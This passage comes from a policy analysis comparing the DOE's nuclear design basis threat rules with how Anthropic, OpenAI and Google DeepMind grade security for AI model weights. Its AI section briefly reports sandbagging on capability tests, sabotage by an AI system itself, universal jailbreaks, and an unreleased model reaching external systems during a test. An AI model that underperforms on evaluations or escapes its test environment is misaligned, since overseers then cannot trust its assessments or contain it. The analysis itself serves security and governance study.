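A security risk assessment is less demanding than a vulnerability assessment. The site has to follow DOE's written rules and show how it would protect the asset, limit the damage, respond to an incident and resume operations, but it doesn't have to show that its guards would defeat attackers.

PL-5 and PL-6 assets always needed the lighter assessment, but PL-7 assets needed it only in special cases, such as proposals to store classified documents or small amounts of nuclear material in a way the rules did not allow.

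This arrangement puts some serious sabotage targets under the lighter assessment. Highly irradiated fuel, for example, is in DOE's lowest attractiveness level because it is so hard to turn into a bomb, yet a radioactive release from it could harm people outside the site. DOE required barriers, controlled access and monitoring for PL-5 radiological material. Whether these measures are enough depends partly on the attacker the DBT assigns to PL-5, which is not public.

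### Exemptions and leftover risk

Under the 2021 and 2024 orders, a site that wanted an exemption had to support its request with whichever of two assessments the asset required. If neither applied, it needed another analysis good enough for an informed decision about the risk. The site also had to identify any stopgap measures and consult DOE's security office, which had 45 business days to reply. The office could advise against an exemption, but neither order gave it a veto.

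These rules covered exemptions from the two orders. The procedure for granting a site relief from the DBT itself, as DOE did for Livermore in 2008, is presumably in the classified text.

The limits on who may accept risk are also in the DBT. In the 2024 order, the Department of Energy said only that a designated federal official "accepts or transmits" the risk for the assets in that official's charge, which presumably means the official either accepts the risk or passes it to someone more senior. In 2007, the department stated openly that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could let a high-risk facility keep operating. That limit may still exist, but the 2024 order does not include it.

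DOE tightened its rules on stopgaps. When an essential part of a site's security failed, the site had to put equivalent protection in place immediately, and a federal official had to approve it. At Y-12 in 2012, the contractor had been able to choose its own stopgaps.

### What can be traced to 2008

The table compares the main ideas in the 2008 policy with what DOE's unclassified orders and briefings showed between 2016 and 2024.

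| Idea in the 2008 policy | Public sign of it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Protection graded by asset | Eight protection levels and a graded threat axis |
| Denial only where the material requires it | Both denial and containment allowed, with no public match to levels |
| A range of attacks | Several "adversary scenarios" in the DBT, including drones |
| Formal acceptance of risk by officials | Kept, with the limits of authority in the classified order |
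| "Representative" and "sensitive" capabilities | None |
| Terrorist methods turned into "tasks" | None |
| Teams that review each site's scenarios | None |
| A smaller attacking force than in 2005 | None, in either direction |

Most of what visibly survived predates the 2008 policy. DOE had graded material since at least 1979, and its 2005 planning manual already named the officials who could accept risk. The range of attacks is the only surviving element that Podonsky presented in 2008 as a major change, and the source of the attack scenarios may have shifted since then. In 2008 each site wrote its own scenarios for a team to review, while the 2021 order required sites to design their defences against scenarios described in the DBT. Sites may still have written others.

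### New reactors and local threats

DOE first departed from a single department-wide baseline in August 2025, when it issued a separate security order for its Office of Nuclear Energy. The department was then pushing to build new reactors quickly. In May, President Trump had ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026.

NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed the order in January. DOE had condensed seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into 23 pages and shared the new rules with the reactor companies but not with the public. DOE has since put the rules online, as NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported in February.

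The change in who defines the hypothetical attacker affected the threat baseline more than the page count did, though the page count attracted the most attention. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) applies "in lieu of" the DBT. The office starts by assessing the local threat at each site. Its own officials then approve the attackers' numbers, capabilities, equipment and tactics, and how much risk to accept.

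This applies to all the office's facilities, including those unrelated to new reactors. One is Idaho National Laboratory, which was among the six long-term Category I sites in 2010. DOE could therefore assume a different attacker for highly enriched uranium in Idaho than for the same material at Y-12. Existing contracts keep their old terms until DOE amends them, so the change may take effect later at some sites.

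Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told NPR that the new rules let companies "write their own ticket" on security. He worried most about theft, because several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium. DOE replied that it had removed nothing significant to security. It described its approach to reactor security as fundamentally similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's and said the main change was in how it spells out the requirements.

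Lyman's phrase overstates one point, because DOE officials specify the attackers and the risk limits, and the company writes a plan to address them. But those officials belong to the office that is trying to get the reactors built. They also have little time to object, because a security plan takes effect automatically unless someone objects in writing within five business days. In that time, officials are supposed to consult DOE's security experts, NNSA and the department's lawyers.

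The effect of the cuts on protection against theft depends largely on the fuel's enrichment. DOE kept its table of nuclear material categories, which places uranium enriched to less than 20 percent no higher than Category IV, whatever the quantity. The 2021 order already required little more than a controlled area and a lock to protect such fuel from theft. The cuts matter more for fuel enriched above 20 percent and for reactors where sabotage could harm people outside the site.

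### The August 2026 order

A year later, on 5 August 2026, DOE extended this approach to the rest of the department outside NNSA. It replaced eight security orders, including those on physical protection and planning, with a single one. The new order did not cancel the DBT, which remains the "baseline planning document" for NNSA. Every other part of the department must develop its own methods of analysis, limits on acceptable risk, and description of the attackers for each site. The wording closely follows the Office of Nuclear Energy's order.

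DOE's contracts were slower to reflect the division. Fermilab, a physics laboratory outside NNSA, replaced the 2021 order in its contract with the new one on 18 August, but the contract still listed the DBT.

Local threat assessments make the most sense at places like Fermilab. A laboratory with little or no bomb material gains nothing from preparing for the kind of raid terrorists might attempt at Pantex. Local officials may also know of dangers that a national document leaves out. Sites could already plan for a stronger attacker than the DBT's if local information pointed to one, and sites outside NNSA can now plan for a weaker one as well.

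At a site with Category I material, local information is a poor guide to the most serious threat, because a group that trains and plans in another state may leave no evidence for a local assessment to find. Officials who treat that lack of evidence as a sign of safety will tend to assume too few attackers.

The new order also gives the same part of the department two ways to bring a weak site up to standard without strengthening its defenses. The invented site with 30 guards had an effectiveness of 0.54 against 12 attackers and needed 0.70. With the consequence set at 1, DOE was tolerating a risk of 0.30, and the site's actual risk was 0.46. Officials could pass the site with the same guards by assuming eight attackers instead of 12, which raises the effectiveness to 0.81, or by keeping the 12 attackers and raising the tolerated risk to 0.46.

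DOE listed "control costs" among the order's aims, alongside responding to new threats and improving how well sites carry out their missions. In 2008 POGO had to infer from timing and unnamed sources that cost had influenced the standard. The 2026 wording mentions cost explicitly, but it describes the whole security programme and doesn't show that any office will use cost to decide which attackers to plan for.

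Only federal officials may still accept a security risk, and they cannot pass that responsibility to a contractor. Contractors must still use a vulnerability assessment or a security risk assessment, "as applicable". But the planning rules no longer list material that could be used in an improvised nuclear device separately from material that thieves might want. They refer only to "special nuclear material", and outside NNSA each office now decides how many attackers might come for it.

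In 2009 Podonsky complained that sites with similar material were protecting it to different standards, which he blamed on uneven use of a single DBT. Under the 2026 order, two sites could comply fully and still prepare to defend the same kind of metal against different attackers.

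## Setting protection for AI model weights by capability, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have also begun to grade protection by what a thief could do with a stolen model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, test how dangerous each new model's abilities are and call for tighter security as those abilities grow. Each company decides for itself which attackers to plan for, as DOE's offices outside NNSA have done since August 2026.

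The companies are protecting a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that a thief may also be able to remove the built-in safeguards. A terrorist group could then use the model for help with a biological weapon, a request that the developer's own service would refuse.

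Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could send it out of the building in a little over two hours.

### RAND's five levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use a scheme that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

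RAND sorted attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched a security level (SL) to each.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies |
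| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

A RAND level resembles a DBT because it starts with an attacker and derives the defence from that. RAND suggested specific measures for each level but cautioned that they were not a complete standard. Google DeepMind adopts each level's goals but not its list of measures, so a company can aim for SL3 without doing everything RAND suggested.

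Researchers have since extended the scheme. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels to knowledge of how to build advanced models, which an employee could give away in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres at the highest level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach that level and expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous. If so, a company will have to keep strengthening its defences to stay at the same level.

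### Which capabilities call for which protection

The table shows the main thresholds in the three companies' frameworks. The Anthropic rows separate what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Developer | What the model can do | Security required or recommended | Attackers considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Add to the risk of severe harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | "SL2+" | Insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states |
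| Google DeepMind | Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | Anyone who could use the model to build more powerful ones |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams | SL4, if the whole industry adopts it | The same, including AI systems |
| OpenAI | Reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A list of security practices | External and internal, not ranked by resources |
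| OpenAI | Reach "Critical" capability in any of these | Halt development until the company has specified adequate controls | External and internal, and the model itself |
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Own plan: at least its existing "ASL-3" protections. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and fairly small teams |
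| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 | Well-resourced groups |
| Anthropic | Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Own plan: ambitious security research and close internal monitoring. Industry: roughly SL4 | Teams backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive |

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels in February 2025. In April 2026 it raised the level for dangerous misuse from SL2 to SL2+, which adds measures such as background checks and a team that looks for insider threats.

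For models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, Google DeepMind chose SL2+ partly because the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources. It thinks they are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group. But they would not have to steal the weights themselves, because a skilled criminal group could do so and then sell the weights or post them online. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be "highly damaging", which is a reason to plan for the most capable likely thief as well as the most likely user.

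Google DeepMind is more open about the trade-off between security and innovation when it discusses cyberattacks. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with such attacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm. It therefore concludes that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. It states this reasoning beside the security level, whereas POGO had to infer a similar trade-off at DOE.

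OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not use RAND's levels. For a model rated High, OpenAI requires practices such as strict limits on who has access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. These must address threats from inside and outside the company, but OpenAI does not say how skilled or well-funded an attacker they should stop. OpenAI could therefore meet every requirement and still leave it unclear whether a state could steal the weights.

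For its highest tier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends defending a model that can automate AI research against teams backed by "top-tier states", but puts the likely requirement at about SL4. In RAND's scheme, SL4 would not be enough against a top-tier state that made the theft a top priority. However, Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker, so its recommendation could rise to SL5.

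### How Anthropic changed the attackers it covers

Anthropic publishes each version of its security standard with a list of changes, so readers can follow the revisions almost line by line. In October 2024 it replaced many of the specific controls in its ASL-3 standard with the results they had to achieve, and clarified which attackers the standard covered.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a state's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

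Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it said the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees might be able to steal the weights, so those employees did not significantly affect the risk. Second, it thought the main danger from models that could do the work of junior AI researchers was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

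The first reason depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a universal jailbreak has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year and theft by an insider has a 2 percent chance. Theft is then about a tenth of the total risk. If better safeguards cut the risk from jailbreaks to 2 percent, theft becomes half of the total, even though the risk from insiders hasn't changed. A company that greatly reduces the risk from jailbreaks should therefore reconsider any decision to leave insiders out.

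The small number of capable employees is also less reassuring for weights than it might be for other assets, because one person with access could make a copy that thousands of people later use. DOE plans for insiders even though an insider at a weapons plant would have to get heavily guarded material past a fence.

POGO objected in 2008 that DOE had relaxed a rule just before it had to meet it, and the same objection could be made to the timing of Anthropic's change. Anthropic's stated reasons were about risk, not its ability to comply, and they could be sound even if the approaching release prompted the company to reconsider the rule. The change did not mean that Anthropic had stopped defending against insiders. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described an insider threat programme, temporary access to weights that required another employee's approval, and fake weights to catch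 intruders. But after May 2025, Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that such measures would stop a sophisticated insider.

A larger change followed in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating junior research work, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its policy. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone.

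Anthropic described this as a response to a collective action problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies have equally capable models and a thief has an 80 percent chance of stealing either one. If one company cuts that chance to 20 percent, the thief can go to the other and still succeed 80 percent of the time, so the danger to the public falls only if both improve.

This argument works against a company pausing on its own, because its competitors would gain ground. It is weaker against better security, which a company can often buy without stopping its work. It also fails when one company is clearly ahead, since only that company's weights are then worth stealing. Anthropic accounts for this case by promising to delay development if it has a model at its highest threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

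The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reviewed the companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and urged Anthropic to reverse a change it had made in version 3.0. The institute thought developers' frameworks in general had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

Anthropic brought insider threats back into its policy in 2026, but only at the highest threshold and mainly as a recommendation to the industry. It thinks developers whose models can automate AI research should be able to stop even malicious employees with the most access from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems.

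### What puts a model in a tier

The security provisions in the three frameworks do not cite DOE's 2008 policy or any design basis threat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to RAND, and OpenAI refers to general information security standards. The comparison with DOE is therefore an inference from the DOE and company documents, and it does not show that the companies borrowed from DOE.

DOE can place an ingot in a category by weighing it and analysing what it contains, but AI developers have to estimate a model's capability from tests, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI plans for "sandbagging", in which a model performs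 worse in a test than it would in real use. If that happens, OpenAI will either find a better test or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's capability.

The AI thresholds are also less stable. DOE's Category I threshold for plutonium metal has stayed the same since at least 1979, while Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, acknowledging that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Even a revision made in good faith can move an unchanged model into a lower tier.

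DOE's treatment of uranium oxide has a closer match in AI security. DOE treats the oxide as less dangerous than metal because a thief would have to process it first. Google DeepMind recommends only SL3 for a model that speeds up AI development, partly because it expects the speedup to come from a system of models and working methods. A thief with the weights alone would have only part of that system.

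### Who sets the attacker and who can lower it

The Secretary of Energy approves the DBT, and DOE has traditionally started from an estimate by the intelligence agencies. Nothing requires the AI companies to start from such an estimate or to explain departing from one. OpenAI may take advice from the US government when it assesses risks, but the company makes the decision itself.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

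All three companies, like DOE, both pay for the protection and set its standard. The companies' policies are easier to criticise than DOE's because they are public. Anyone could see which insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025, but the number of attackers DOE removed from its baseline in 2008 is still not public.

Two of the companies can also relax their requirements based on what competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if that security matches what others apply to similar models, and sets no comparable conditions.

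DOE has no equivalent rule. A theft from Pantex would still be dangerous even if plutonium were poorly guarded abroad, because each theft adds material for another bomb. Stealing a model's weights adds much less danger if an equally capable model is already public. The companies' reasoning is therefore sounder for weights than it would be for plutonium, but only if the models are equivalent and the competitor's weights are already easy to get.

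### Who checks

DOE's inspectors stage mock attacks, and GAO can read the classified standard and report to Congress. The companies also test their defences by hiring specialists to try to break in. They have begun to involve outsiders, but on terms they largely choose.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept the weights safe. A broader outside review of a risk report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model at the highest threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them.

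OpenAI requires regular outside audits of its security controls and says it will publish summaries, while Google DeepMind promises less. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI policy research group GovAI welcomed the higher security level but complained that the company did not say when it would involve outside experts or who could block a release.

Independent inspection would not guarantee good security, as Y-12 showed, but DOE's inspectors caught the failure at Livermore. Livermore had an approved plan, so outside reviewers who look mainly at an AI company's procedures could miss the same kind of problem.

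### When a company misses a requirement

A DOE site that does not meet the security standard needs temporary protective measures and an official willing to accept the risk, unless DOE exempts the site or replaces the standard.

OpenAI has the strictest rule on paper. The company must halt further development if a model reaches Critical capability before it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified these when it published the rule in April 2025.

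The gap mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then began rewriting its framework and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run. It was also tightening its controls after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

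The pause may not have been the halt that the 2025 rule required, because that rule covers further development in general and OpenAI described pausing a particular run. DOE and OpenAI both had to rewrite a standard as its requirements were about to apply, but DOE's 2008 policy assumed weaker attackers, while OpenAI announced stronger safeguards.

Anthropic relies more on publishing its security goals and reporting its progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments". It says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Stockton accused DOE of lowering its goals for almost exactly that reason. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must promptly tell its board about confirmed violations that pose a material safety risk. It does not have to stop work on the model, except in particular circumstances that depend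 on its competitors.

Google DeepMind can proceed with a model that lacks the recommended security if it judges the existing security adequate or thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. DOE has no equivalent of the second exception, because releasing plutonium to the public is not under consideration.

### Where the comparison breaks down

DOE's accounting should eventually reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the material will be missing. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so if the access logs are incomplete, the developer may not know about the theft until someone uses the copy.

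Recapture has no useful counterpart for model weights, because a company that finds and deletes a stolen copy cannot know that it was the only one. The remaining strategies are denial and a form of containment that slows attackers down. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte model in the earlier example takes nine days to send instead of two hours, which gives the company more time to notice. Once the copy is outside, containment has failed permanently.

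Consolidation, by contrast, works for weights as it does for plutonium, since each copy a company deletes is one fewer to defend. Deleting a spare copy is also far faster than packing plutonium was at Livermore. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops but would increasingly hold them only in data centres.

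A model's known capability can also rise after the developer has set its protection, as users find better ways to prompt the model, connect it to new tools or train it further. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools that others are likely to add. Under the conditional risk formula, a company that tolerates a risk of 0.1 needs defences with an effectiveness of 0.60 when the consequence of theft is 0.25, and 0.80 if new methods double that consequence to 0.5. The company can then strengthen its defences, but a thief who already has the weights can use the new methods too.

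A developer should therefore set protection by what a model can do when tested and by what it might be able to do during the years when its weights are worth stealing. The developer might be able to relax that protection later if equally capable models become public. DOE, by contrast, cannot expect its material to become safe to leave unguarded, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.
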